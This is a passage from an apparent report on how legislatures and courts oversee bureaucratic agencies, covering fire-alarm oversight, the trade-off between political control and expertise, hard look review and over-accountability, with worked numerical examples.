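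A legislature can also combine fire alarms with police patrols by using a group's messages to decide which proposals to inspect. In the example without a penalty, a quarter of the "worse" messages are false. An inspection is worth 0.038 to the legislature if the group has condemned the proposal, but only 0.008 if the group has praised it. If the group expected every complaint to lead to an inspection, it would gain nothing from a false complaint.

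### When delegation becomes abdication

The sociologist Max Weber argued that bureaucrats keep their advantage over elected politicians by keeping what they know secret, and many later writers concluded that a legislature that delegates to experts has in effect given up its power. Others replied that Congress picks the officials, sets the budgets and can punish disobedience. Lupia and McCubbins think both sides overlooked that even a legislature with every reward and punishment at its disposal can't use them well unless it knows which one a decision deserves. They conclude that delegation amounts to abdication if and only if the agency knows so much more than the legislature that the legislature can't tell the agency's good decisions from its bad ones.

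In the example, a legislature that hears nothing accepts 0.1 from an agency that wants 0.1 and would accept 0.6 from an agency that wants 0.6, so the outcome depends only on what the agency wants. If the legislature can tell these proposals apart, the agency has a reason to change what it proposes. An agency that wants 0.9 knows that the legislature would refuse 0.9 in favour of the existing 0.2, so it can offer 0.75, which the legislature accepts because it is closer to 0.5. The policy has moved toward what the legislature wants without anyone rejecting or punishing anything. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), a companion article, also derives the conditions under which delegation produces more effective government and those under which it amounts to abdication.

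All of this depends on the legislature being able to reject a proposal. Lupia and McCubbins treat it as a single decision-maker who can choose to keep the status quo. In the earlier example of the president's veto, a perfectly honest informant would not have helped the House and the Senate, because they already knew what the agency had done. The equivalence holds best where a proposal needs approval before it takes effect, or where a court will block it based on the complaint.

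### Groups more extreme than the legislature

In *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a short comment published alongside *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Bawn (1994) accepts Lupia and McCubbins's logic but thinks they illustrate it with the wrong interest groups. In the case she criticises, the groups' ideal points lie between those of Congress and the agency. The groups that report on a real regulator are usually those that gain from its decisions and those that pay for them. Legislators answer to both, and a bill is a compromise among many legislators, so Congress's ideal point will nearly always lie between the groups'. The agency's will too, because both politicians and groups influence it.

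Bawn also thinks the argument misidentifies what Congress is uncertain about. Congress knows well what the Sierra Club (an environmental group) and the National Coal Association think about air quality standards, but it is less likely to know what current policy is achieving.

She doesn't work out the consequences in numbers, but the pollution example can be used to do so. Suppose everyone knows that the Sierra Club's ideal point is 1 and the coal association's is 0. The existing limit is again 0.2 and Congress wants 0.5. The Sierra Club will support any proposal above 0.2, including 0.95, which is too strict for Congress. Yet if Congress follows its advice, policy ends up 0.23 from Congress's ideal point on average, about as close as when Congress followed the group that was 80 percent likely to be honest. A known extremist can be a useful informant when policy is far from where Congress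 wants it, because both want to move it in the same direction. The coal association's unsupported word is useless here because it will condemn every proposal above 0.2, including those Congress would prefer to the existing limit.

But if the existing limit is 0.45, Congress would prefer only proposals between 0.45 and 0.55. The Sierra Club will support everything above 0.45, and almost all of those proposals would go too far for Congress, so Congress does best to ignore the advice and keep the limit it has. An extreme group's reports therefore become less useful as policy gets close to what Congress wants, and a Congress that doesn't know whether the current limit is 0.2 or 0.45 doesn't know whether to listen. This seems to me the more damaging half of Bawn's comment, because reputation and penalties don't fix the problem.

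Extreme groups may also complain too often. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) gives an example from the federal courts. Three-judge panels decide appeals, and the Supreme Court can't follow them all closely. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller noted in 1998 that a panel judge who agrees with the Supreme Court can act as an alarm by publishing a dissent when her colleagues depart from its doctrine. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec later built a formal model that partly confirmed this, but they found that a judge with extreme views will dissent over small departures that the Supreme Court would rather let pass, and the Court may start to ignore her. In a legislature, false alarms also waste time. In Lee Jongkon's 2019 model, listed on ScienceGate, biased interest groups falsely accuse agencies and delay their work.

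### Neutral monitors, allies and rivals

A legislature can choose whom to listen to. In 1999 Rui de Figueiredo, Pablo Spiller and Santiago Urbiztondo studied its choice among a neutral monitor, a group that shares its aims, and groups that compete with one another. The pollution example roughly illustrates what each can offer.

A neutral monitor has no reason to lie. Congress created one in 1921, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits agencies and investigates them when members ask. If it knew where every proposal lay, it would reduce the average loss to 0.21. But it has to search for that information at Congress's expense, which makes it more like a police patrol than a fire alarm. An allied group already knows how a decision will affect its own members and can report this at no charge to Congress. But Congress may be wrong about whose ally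 the group is, as it was with the group that claimed to speak for households. Lupia and McCubbins therefore recommend combining screening with penalties and checks.

Rival groups can be useful to Congress even if it trusts neither, provided they can prove their claims. Suppose the Sierra Club and the coal association can each produce studies showing exactly where a proposal lies. The Sierra Club will produce them to stop a proposal below 0.2 or to get one between 0.2 and 0.8 passed. The coal association will produce them if the proposal is above 0.8. In every case, one of the groups gains from showing Congress the truth. Without proof, the two groups would contradict each other about every proposal, and Congress would learn no more than it could from the Sierra Club alone.

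Cameron and Gordon reach a similar conclusion about elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to publicise an incumbent's failures. They find that challengers' reports could be extremely informative to voters, more so than activists' reports, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can call the report fake and many voters will disregard it.

Competition also requires both sides to take part. Bawn notes that regulation typically sets an organised interest against a disorganised one, such as producers against consumers or established firms against potential entrants. The organised side understands the agency's proposals and has a reputation to protect, while the other side must first spend effort to learn what a proposal would do. If the coal association is organised and the people who breathe the air are not, no one speaks up about a proposal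 to loosen the limit from 0.2 to 0.1, and the coal association keeps its studies to itself.

### Alarms that sound for one kind of mistake

When only one side complains, the effect goes beyond the single decision, because officials learn which of their mistakes will get them into trouble. Cameron and Gordon give an example from the economist Canice Prendergast's work. Students complain to the professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low, but never when the assistant marks them too high. A professor who relies on complaints will hear only about the marks that are too low, and the assistant will notice this.

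Drug regulators are in a similar position. Suppose an official thinks that a new drug is 90 percent likely to be safe. If she approves it and it harms people, there is an 80 percent chance that someone will complain to Congress. If she refuses it and it is safe, the patients it would have helped may never hear of it, so suppose the chance of a complaint is 5 percent. The overall risk of a complaint is then 8 percent if she approves the drug and 4.5 percent if she refuses it. An official who wants to avoid complaints will refuse a drug that is nine times as likely to be safe as harmful. Congress gets a policy it wouldn't have chosen, even though every complaint it receives is true.

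*Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann 1996) studies this kind of imbalance. It examines how uneven flows of outside information lead to uneven rules of control when the principal knows less than the agency and takes cues from the media, interest groups and constituents. In the drug case, a legislature that understood the imbalance might treat a complaint about a harmful drug more leniently than its severity seemed to call for, or send patrols to look at refusals, which generate few alarms. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn 1998) argues that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when the principal's instruments of oversight are simple and the signals it receives are coarse compared with the complexity of what the agency regulates. A complaint that a drug hurt someone is coarse in this sense because it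 doesn't show whether the official took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

Moving supervision inside the agency doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, presents a choice between two flawed overseers. Internal overseers tend to be biased against the public that the agency deals with. Outside monitoring makes officials worry too much about being investigated, and a police officer who fears a complaint more than an unsolved crime can avoid one by making fewer stops.

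## Models that weigh political control against expertise

In the model of Lupia and McCubbins, the agency already knows what its proposal will do, and the legislature has to find out. But real agencies have to work to learn things, and the controls a legislature imposes affect how much they learn. A control that keeps an agency close to politicians' wishes may leave it without the knowledge that politicians hoped to gain by delegating.

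### Predictable agencies and independent ones

Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, models this trade-off for a coalition of legislators who want the agency to get the technical facts right and to balance competing interests as they intended. Bawn argues that procedures good for one of these aims are often bad for the other. For example, a law might let a panel of scientists with fixed terms choose a pollution limit. The panel will learn a lot about the pollutant, but nobody can foresee how it will weigh health against jobs. If the agency must instead clear each step with the committees that wrote the law, it will do what the committees expect but find out little that they didn't already know.

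The coalition in Bawn's model chooses the agency's average preferences and its degree of independence. According to Wikisum's *Bawn. 1995. Political control versus expertise*, she treats procedures as deciding how much an agency hears from the industries it regulates, from committees and from its own professionals. The coalition can't predict the agency's exact preferences. More independence makes them harder to predict, but it also lets the agency use more of what it knows about a policy's consequences. In Bawn's words, legislators "trade uncertainty about policy consequences for uncertainty about agency behavior".

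An example with invented numbers shows how the best choice depends on the subject. Let the legislature's loss be the square of the distance between the policy it gets and the policy it would want if it knew the facts, so that missing by two units is four times as bad as missing by one. If technical and political uncertainty are unrelated, the losses they cause add up. Suppose committee clearance leaves 80 percent of the technical uncertainty and adds 0.5 of political uncertainty, an independent panel leaves 10 percent and adds 3, and a mixed procedure leaves 40 percent and adds 1.

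| Technical uncertainty at the start | Loss with committee clearance | Loss with mixed procedure | Loss with independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The legislature does best with clearance when it already understands the problem fairly well, and with the panel when it understands very little. If political uncertainty doubles, the mixed procedure beats the panel even in the bottom row, by 6 to 7. In Bawn's general result, the best procedures likewise maximise technical competence, maximise political control or combine the two, depending on the two kinds of uncertainty.

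Independence can also help for a reason unrelated to expertise. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argues that moderate insulation from elected politicians can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, because a politician is almost always to one side of the majority. Suppose a president is equally likely to be 3 units to the left or 3 units to the right of the majority, and an agency is always 3 units to the left. If either has full control, the squared distance between policy and the majority's position is 9. If policy lands halfway between the president and the agency, it is 3 units off half the time and exactly right the other half, so the average squared distance is 4.5.

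Legislators may also want insulation to protect a law from their successors. Gersen cites Craig Volden's finding that state legislators use insulated boards more when they face greater political uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about who will hold power later. Bawn's coalition is instead uncertain about the agency.

### When a burden makes an agency learn more

Bawn assumes that agencies with more discretion have more reason to acquire expertise. Stephenson, in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, points out that she doesn't derive this. He works out how much an agency will choose to learn when it faces an "enactment cost," which is whatever it must go through to adopt a new rule but not to leave things as they are, such as building an elaborate record.

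His main example is a ban on asbestos. The more effort the Environmental Protection Agency puts into research, the more likely it is to learn the ban's true net benefit. If it learns nothing, it has to act on what it believed at the start.

Research is worth doing only if it might change the decision. An agency that strongly expects to favour or oppose the ban therefore has little reason to do any. Stephenson proves that the agency does the most research when the enactment cost equals the benefit it expects from the ban before doing research, because it is then undecided. Raising the enactment cost therefore leads an agency to do more research if it would otherwise regulate without it, and less if it would otherwise do nothing.

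Suppose, using numbers that are not Stephenson's, that the ban's net benefit is equally likely to be 10 or −6, so the agency expects 2. A study would take the agency 3.2 units of effort and show which value is right. Suppose also that the legislature wants exactly what the agency wants, and that any study burdens the legislature half as much as it burdens the agency, because the staff would otherwise do other useful work.

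| Enactment cost | What the agency does without a study | What a study is worth to the agency | Does it do the study? | Legislature's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bans | 3.0 | No | 2.0 |
| 1 | Bans | 3.5 | Yes | 3.4 |
| 4 | Does nothing | 3.0 | No | 0 |

In Stephenson's model, the legislature gains by putting a small burden on an agency even when the two agree completely. The agency bears more of the cost of research than the legislature does, so it does too little research. A larger burden wipes out the gain because the agency then neither studies the ban nor adopts it.

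Stephenson also considers an overseer who disagrees with the agency. The best burden for this overseer lies between the one that would align the agency's choices with the overseer's and the one that would make the agency do the most research. An overseer who favors regulation more than the agency does may therefore still want to make regulating harder. Earlier writers on procedure, including McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, generally treated an agency's expertise as fixed, which implies that such an overseer would only want to make regulating easier.

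Search warrants work in a similar way. If applying for a warrant is tedious, a police officer who would search a house on a hunch will investigate more first, to be surer the search is worth it. An officer who would search only with firm evidence will investigate less, because even a successful investigation would leave him with the application to complete.

Whoever sets the burden therefore has to know what the agency would do if it stayed uninformed, and a legislature that delegates because it lacks information may not know this. Stephenson also assumes that the burden is the same whether or not the agency has done its research, and that the overseer can promise beforehand not to reverse the decision. He thinks agencies would probably learn more if well-informed ones faced a lighter burden, but he leaves the proof to later work. The model also leaves out the staff time that demanding review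 can take away from research.

Other models also assume that learning the facts takes effort. Gersen and Stephenson both describe Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz's 2004 result that a legislature may prefer an official whose views are fairly far from its own, because only such an official will make the effort to find out the facts. In Dezső Szalay's 2005 model, a principal may gain by forbidding intermediate choices, since an agent who has to take a relatively extreme position has more reason to find out which position is right. In Gailmard's model, legislators can investigate too. The more they disagree with the agency, the more they gain from knowing the facts themselves, and once they know them they have less reason to grant discretion.

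### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to compare a narrow grant, a procedure and later checks in the same setting. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces models of this kind back to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work.

A legislature wants a safety standard to have the right strictness, *t*. Any value of *t* from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and only the agency learns which it is. The agency always wants a stricter standard, *t* + *b*. The legislature's loss is the squared distance between the standard and *t*.

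If the legislature gives no discretion, its best choice is to write 0 into the statute, and its average loss is 1/3. If it gives full discretion, the agency chooses *t* + *b* and the loss is *b*². With *b* = 0.6 the loss is 0.36, so the legislature would rather fix the standard than leave it entirely to the agency.

A ceiling is better than either. Under a ceiling the agency can choose any standard up to some maximum *c*. It will choose the maximum whenever *t* is more than *c* − *b*. The best single standard for a range of equally likely values of *t* is the middle of the range, so *c* should be halfway between *c* − *b* and 1, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*. The ceiling then binds with probability *b*, and the average loss in those cases is *b*²/3. In the remaining cases the agency is free and the loss is *b*². Altogether the loss is

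(1 − *b*)*b*² + *b*(*b*²/3) = *b*² − (2/3)*b*³.

With *b* = 0.6 the best ceiling is 0.4, it binds 60 percent of the time, and the loss is 0.216.

Now suppose a procedure cuts *b* to 0.3 but adds a loss *v*, from delay or from information that the agency fails to collect. (*v* is the cost of the control in the substitution test set out at the start.) Without a ceiling, the total loss is 0.09 + *v*, so the procedure alone beats the ceiling alone if *v* is below 0.126. If the legislature uses both, the best ceiling loosens from 0.4 to 0.7 and the total loss falls to 0.072 + *v*, so the legislature should grant more discretion but still limit it.

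The procedure makes a ceiling much less valuable. Adding one saves 0.144 without the procedure and only 0.018 with it. If legislators find a ceiling hard to agree on, they may reasonably do without one once the procedure is in place.

A procedure could cut *b* by becoming more burdensome as the standard gets stricter. Suppose the agency's own loss is the squared distance from *t* + *b*. A burden that adds 0.6 to that loss for each extra unit of strictness will make the agency choose a standard 0.3 units less strict. A burden of 1.2 for each unit would make it choose exactly *t*, even if the legislature doesn't know *t*. Stephenson notes that a limit on discretion is a special case of this approach, in which some choices carry no burden and others carry a prohibitive one. He reports that Gailmard found limits preferable to such burdens only under a small set of special conditions. In the example,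 though, the legislature would have to know *b* to set the burden correctly, and *v* would have to stay small. Hearings and studies also take time, which the legislature may care about.

Suppose instead that the legislature sets no ceiling and checks decisions after the agency makes them. The checks cost nothing, catch a share *q* of decisions, and undo a share *r* of the loss from each one they catch. The loss is then 0.36 × (1 − *qr*), which is no higher than the ceiling's 0.216 only if *qr* is at least 0.4. If checks can undo 80 percent of the loss, they need to catch at least half of the decisions. If they can undo only 30 percent, checking every decision still leaves a loss of 0.252, which is higher than the ceiling's. More generally, *qr* has to be at least two thirds of *b*, so the checks have to be better when the agency's aims are further from the legislature's.

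| Arrangement, with *b* = 0.6 at the start | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.360 |
| Standard fixed at 0 | 0.333 |
| Ceiling of 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Procedure that cuts *b* to 0.3 | 0.090 + *v* |
| The same procedure with a ceiling of 0.7 | 0.072 + *v* |
| Free checks with *qr* = 0.2 | 0.288 |
| Free checks with *qr* = 0.4 | 0.216 |

Checks, like the procedure, widen the best grant of discretion, but a limit is still useful. If *qr* is 0.4 and checks correct only the cases in which the standard is too strict, the best ceiling is about 0.54 and the loss falls to 0.139.

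The values of *q* and *r* can also differ between legislators. Members of the committee that oversees an agency may hear of problems sooner and be able to do more about them. If *qr* is 0.5 for them and 0.2 for everyone else, committee members will prefer a wide grant with oversight and the others will prefer the ceiling. Gersen cites a 1997 study in which Bawn found that members who sit on an agency's oversight committee are less likely to seek limits on its discretion in advance. This fits the idea that oversight and advance limits are substitutes, although members may also join committees that oversee agencies they already like and so have less reason to restrain.

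### Deterrence and other complications

The example's most important omission is deterrence. The agency chooses *t* + 0.6 whether or not it expects a check, so the threshold of 0.4 applies only to checks that repair damage without deterring it.

Suppose instead that checks repair nothing, but the agency expects a penalty that grows with the squared distance from *t*. If the agency weighs that expected penalty *w* times as heavily as missing its own preferred standard by the same distance, it will depart from *t* by *b*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1 the departure halves to 0.3, as it did under the procedure. To match the ceiling, *w* needs to be only about 0.29, which the legislature could reach by checking one decision in ten and making the penalty ten times as heavy as it would be with every decision checked. So checks with *r* = 0 can replace a narrow grant if the agency fears them enough. The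 legislature still has to learn *t* in the cases it checks, or it will punish strict standards that were right.

An agency may propose standards further from *t* if it expects them to be corrected without penalty. Suppose a check on every decision halves the agency's departure from *t*, which removes three quarters of the squared loss. By the earlier calculation, this is far more than enough to replace the ceiling. But if the agency faces no penalty for reversals, it can propose a standard 1.2 units too strict and end up 0.6 units above *t*, the level it wanted.

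The example also assumes that the agency knows *t* without doing research. If it had to do research, a procedure might make it learn more or less, as in Stephenson's model, so *v* could even be negative. A ceiling also affects research, because an agency that already expects to choose the maximum has little reason to find out exactly how high *t* is.

The legislature in the example also knows *b*, whereas Bawn's coalition is unsure of the agency's preferences. If *b* were equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, its average would still be 0.6, but the legislature's expected loss from full discretion would be 0.72 instead of 0.36.

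The result also depends on the assumption that *t* can take any value between −1 and 1. Anesi and Seidmann show that if *t* can take only a limited number of values, the best grants have a different structure, which approaches Holmström's as the number of values grows. In the pollution example from the start of the report, the right limit was either 4 or 8. If the agency wanted a limit 1.5 units too high, the legislature could permit only 4 and 8. The agency would then choose correctly each time, because when 4 is right it would like 5.5, which is closer to 4 than to 8. An agency with *b* = 1 would get the same two options. Anesi and Seidmann also find that when the number of values is limited, the principle that closer allies should get more discretion can fail.

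Finally, because the ceiling in the example has no exceptions, the agency must choose 0.4 when *t* is 1, even though both it and the legislature would prefer a stricter standard. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet compare a fixed range of permitted policies with an arrangement in which the executive may go outside the range if the other political faction agrees. In the example, the agency would want to exceed 0.4 in 60 percent of cases, and the legislature would want a standard above 0.4 in only half of those, so whoever gives consent would have to be able to identify that half.

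## Models and legal cases on the duty to give reasons

The checks in these examples work only if the reviewer can tell good decisions from bad ones. Most judges who review US agencies are generalists, and few of them could say how much lead factory air can safely contain. American courts have therefore reviewed the agency's explanation for a decision more than the decision itself. The duty to explain is partly an ex ante control, because the agency knows about it before deciding, and partly an ex post one, because a judge may later find the explanation inadequate and strike down the rule.

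### What the courts require

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that a court may review only "the grounds invoked by the agency", as *Remedial Discretion and Judicial Supremacy* summarises the rule. Government lawyers therefore can't save a decision by offering a better reason than the agency gave at the time. In *Chenery*, managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange the shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission said that earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently, and it didn't consider whether another argument supported the refusal because the Commission hadn't relied on one. The Commission then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience with reorganisations,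 and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" agency decisions, and the Supreme Court explained what makes an agency's reasoning arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the road safety agency had repealed a requirement that new cars protect people automatically, with either airbags or automatic belts. It reasoned that manufacturers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The Court held that this did not justify abandoning airbags, and that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if the agency ignores an important aspect of the problem, relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute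 to expertise. In 1984 the transportation secretary reinstated the requirement, with a clause that would cancel it if enough states passed seat-belt laws.

Lawyers call this "hard look" review. The phrase first meant that the agency had to take a hard look at the problem, and later that the court takes a hard look at the agency (Stephenson 2006, *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*).

One of his cases, *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), illustrates the process. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited the lead in workplace air to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. A federal appeals court spent 16 pages on the disputed health evidence and upheld the limit, but it found too little evidence that certain industries could meet it, either technically or financially. OSHA took about a decade to address this gap in later rulemakings, and in 1991 the courts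 upheld most of the new rules.

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court held that judges may not require agencies to use procedures beyond those in a statute or the Constitution. A lower court had rejected a rule on nuclear waste because it thought the agency's hearings were too thin. Although judges can't order another hearing, they can still find that the agency's explanation is inadequate without one. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson observe that this demand for reasons often leads agencies to adopt extra procedures anyway.

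A stated reason can also fail because it wasn't the real one. In 2018 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court thought the evidence could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back by five votes to four because the stated reason was contrived. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The plaintiffs had obtained some of these documents through court-ordered disclosure, which agencies seldom face. Without them, the judges would have had only Ross's plausible explanation. With the forms due at the printer, the administration dropped the question.

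### Catching errors

Defenders of hard look review usually argue that it catches mistakes. An agency that can't connect its evidence to its conclusion has probably reasoned badly, and a judge may notice. Defenders also think that review by outsiders counteracts overconfidence, tunnel vision and the influence of narrow interest groups. They expect officials who must explain themselves to think harder, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

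Critics reply that judges can't assess explanations any better than they can assess policies. Stephenson contrasts two legal scholars' reactions to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which an appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos products. The court said the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk, and it criticized the agency's economic analysis. Cass Sunstein thought the judges had made their own errors and gone beyond the statute, but he approved of the result because it kept the agency from relying on unjustified assumptions. Thomas McGarity thought the judges lacked the expertise to make these criticisms and "almost certainly got it wrong".

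A reviewer who makes mistakes can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 rules are sound, and that a court upholds 90 percent of the sound rules and 60 percent of the unsound ones. It will strike down 7 sound rules and 12 unsound ones. Ignoring the effort of writing explanations, review is then worthwhile if an unsound rule does at least about 0.6 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If the court upholds both kinds at the same rate, its choices are no better than random. Review would then help only if an unsound rule did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a sound one does good, in which case having no rules at all would be even better.

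The political scientist Martin Shapiro makes a more basic objection. He argues that agencies reach their decisions first and then hire lawyers to write justifications for them. If so, a judge who reads the explanation closely is testing the lawyers' skill and does not learn why the agency decided as it did.

### Reasons as an expensive signal

Stephenson grants for the sake of argument that judges understand nothing in the agency's record and that staff can write a plausible defence of any decision. An impressive record still takes staff time that the agency could have spent on something else, and a judge can tell thousands of hours of work from a couple of days. The judge can therefore infer how much the agency wants the rule.

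In one of his examples, OSHA knows how many lives a proposed limit would save each year, while the court knows only that every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely. OSHA thinks the limit is worthwhile if it saves at least 12 lives, but the court wants at least 18. If OSHA issues the rule without an explanation, the court can infer that it saves between 12 and 20 lives, or 16 on average, and will strike it down. If OSHA also files a record, and values the resources this takes as much as saving four lives, the court can infer that the rule saves at least 16 lives, because otherwise OSHA would not have spent those resources. The average is then 18, so the court upholds the rule even if it understood none of the record.

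OSHA will not issue rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives. Critics call this kind of effect "ossification" and regard it as an unintended result of overzealous review. Stephenson suggests that preventing such rules may be the purpose of review, since the court would not have wanted them.

Half the rules the court upholds save fewer than 18 lives, and the average is exactly 18, so by its own standards the court does no better than if it struck down every rule. If it could commit in advance to demanding a record worth six lives, OSHA would send it only rules the court wanted.

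The argument also needs the agency and the court to share some goals. Lupia and McCubbins found that a costly act shows how much someone cares about a change, but this tells an observer little if the two want different things. Stephenson gives an example in which the goals partly overlap. A rule will save between 0 and 20 lives and bring OSHA an unrelated political benefit worth between 0 and 20 lives, which the court doesn't care about. OSHA wants to regulate if the total is at least 10, and the court wants at least 15 lives saved. Stephenson calculates that a record costing the equivalent of 10 lives would persuade the court. But the calculation treats every total as equally likely, although totals near 20 are much more likely than totals near 40. With that corrected, the record has to cost the equivalent of 15 lives, and 44 percent of the rules the court then upholds save fewer lives than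 it wants.

Judges don't describe their work this way, though Stephenson collects remarks that come close. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume" of an agency's proceedings on nuclear waste impressive. Such remarks are weak evidence, because a long record may also be a careful one. A better test would compare agencies with different resources. If judges learn from the content of a record, an agency with better lawyers and economists can satisfy them with less effort. If they learn from the effort behind it, they will come to expect more from that agency and its advantage will fade. In that second case, a long explanation that an AI system wrote in seconds would signal almost nothing. Stephenson leaves the testing to others but warns against using the share of rules that courts strike down as a measure, because agencies that expect a hostile court will write better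 records or drop the rule.

### Effort that the reviewer can't see

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model how oversight affects the parts of an agency's work that its reviewer cannot see. A court can see whether an agency answered the comments it received, but it is much less able to see whether the science was sound or whether staff spent enough time talking to engineers. The agency decides whether to propose a rule and how much visible and hidden effort to put into it. The overseer, which could be a court or OIRA, can only approve or veto the rule. Both want a good rule, but the overseer values the status quo more than the agency does, and only the agency bears the burden of the effort.

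In an example with invented numbers, the quality of a rule is 4(√*v* + √*h*), where *v* is visible effort and *h* is hidden effort, and the agency's cost is half the square of its total effort. The agency values the status quo at 4. The overseer values it at 9, so it will approve only rules whose quality it expects to be at least 9.

| Arrangement | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost to the agency |
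|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Overseer sees only visible effort | 2.45 | 0.47 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Overseer sees all effort | 1.27 | 1.27 | 9.0 | 3.2 |

Hidden effort can't influence the overseer's decision, so the agency adds visible effort until the overseer expects a quality of 9. Hidden effort falls by half, because each extra hour is harder for staff who are already busy with the record. If the two kinds of work strongly reinforce each other, however, more visible effort may increase hidden effort. Even when hidden effort falls, the rule improves, because the rise in total effort outweighs the poor balance. *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (Wagner 2025) similarly argues that, in practice, hard look review makes agencies concentrate on contested facts instead of building trustworthy processes.

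The agency in this example would like the overseer to see everything, because it could then satisfy the overseer at a cost of 3.2 instead of 4.3. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that forcing agencies to disclose more is the wrong reform, and that making overseers more expert or disclosure easier would be better. Their conclusion seems right for disclosure of an agency's effort but not of its motives. The Commerce Department had an incentive to hide how the census question came about, and the model isn't meant for agencies whose main goals the overseer would reject.

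If the overseer values the status quo at 9.5, the agency gives up, because the visible effort it would need leaves it worse off than having no rule. If the overseer could see all of the agency's effort, the agency would go ahead.

The effect on society depends on what is wrong with the agency. Suppose first that the problem is slack. Society agrees with the agency that the status quo is worth 4, but it doesn't count the agency's effort because the officials are only giving up leisure. Society gets 8 without an overseer and 9 with the overseer in the table. It would do best with an overseer that demands about 9.2, far more than society itself requires, because that is the most the agency will tolerate. If the overseer demands 9.5, society is left with the status quo. So society wants an overseer that is biased against regulation, but slightly too much bias does much more harm than slightly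 too little.

Now suppose the problem is drift. Society agrees with the overseer that the status quo is worth 9, and it does count effort as a loss, because staff would otherwise do other useful work. Without an overseer, society gets a rule worth 8 minus 2 for effort, or 6. With one, it gets 9 minus 4.3, or 4.7. The overseer pushes the agency to improve the rule only until it is as good as the status quo, so all the effort is wasted. Oversight helps only if it makes the agency give up, which a ban on such rules would also do. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore conclude that, when drift is the problem, society does at least as well by either banning the rule or dropping oversight.

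By the substitution test, this kind of review can justify a wider grant to a lazy agency but not to one with different aims. The conclusion about agencies with different aims is less secure, because it assumes that the overseer can't commit itself to demanding more than it needs to be satisfied, and that drift consists only of wanting new rules too much. The second assumption doesn't fit *State Farm*, where the road safety agency wanted a rule too little.

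### When accountability makes an agent behave worse

The agencies in these models care about policy and effort, but officials also care about keeping their jobs. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson 2014) argues that this can lead a well-meaning official to act against the interests of the person she answers to. In its example, a transportation secretary must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in new cars. She knows more than the president about whether the cameras are worth the cost, and he is unsure how good a secretary she is. She therefore has a reason to do what he expects a good secretary to do, even if her evidence supports the opposite decision.

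Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the president thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the secretary is too close to the carmakers and would refuse the cameras whatever the evidence. An honest secretary would find them worthwhile half the time. If the secretary refuses, the president's suspicion rises to 46 percent, and if she requires them, it falls to zero. An honest secretary who wants to keep her job may therefore require cameras she knows are a waste of money. If every honest secretary does this, the share of correct decisions falls from 85 percent to 50 percent. The president can then identify the captured secretaries, but the honest ones make worse decisions.

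Gersen and Stephenson call it pandering when an official picks the popular policy against her own judgment. They describe four other patterns: taking bold risks to look capable, sticking with a policy after the evidence has turned against it, treating unpopular groups too harshly, and treating sympathetic groups too generously. A duty to give reasons would protect the honest secretary if the president could check her evidence. If he can't, a captured secretary can file a study that looks like an honest one, and she may want the refusal badly enough to pay for a long study.

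One remedy is to shield some decisions from accountability, for example by giving officials longer terms. Another is to add an overseer, but Gersen and Stephenson warn that this can make things worse. In *Ex Post Review and Expert Policymaking*, Patty and Turner model an expert who makes a recommendation and an overseer with different goals who accepts or rejects it. They find that the prospect of review sometimes leads the expert to make bad choices, which makes the expert less accountable to the overseer, who may then do better to give up review entirely. Whether this happens depends on how far the two disagree, how much the decision matters and how uncertain the right choice is.

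Turner's *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance* finds that an agency can make full use of its expertise if the overseer reviews only the agency's effort. If the overseer also judges the content of the policy, the agency may obscure what it is doing, and the overseer is sometimes better off reviewing procedure alone. This lends some support to courts that review only the agency's explanation. The finding fits *State Farm* less well, because the court there asked whether the agency should have considered airbags, which is partly a question of substance.

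### What a reasons requirement cannot do

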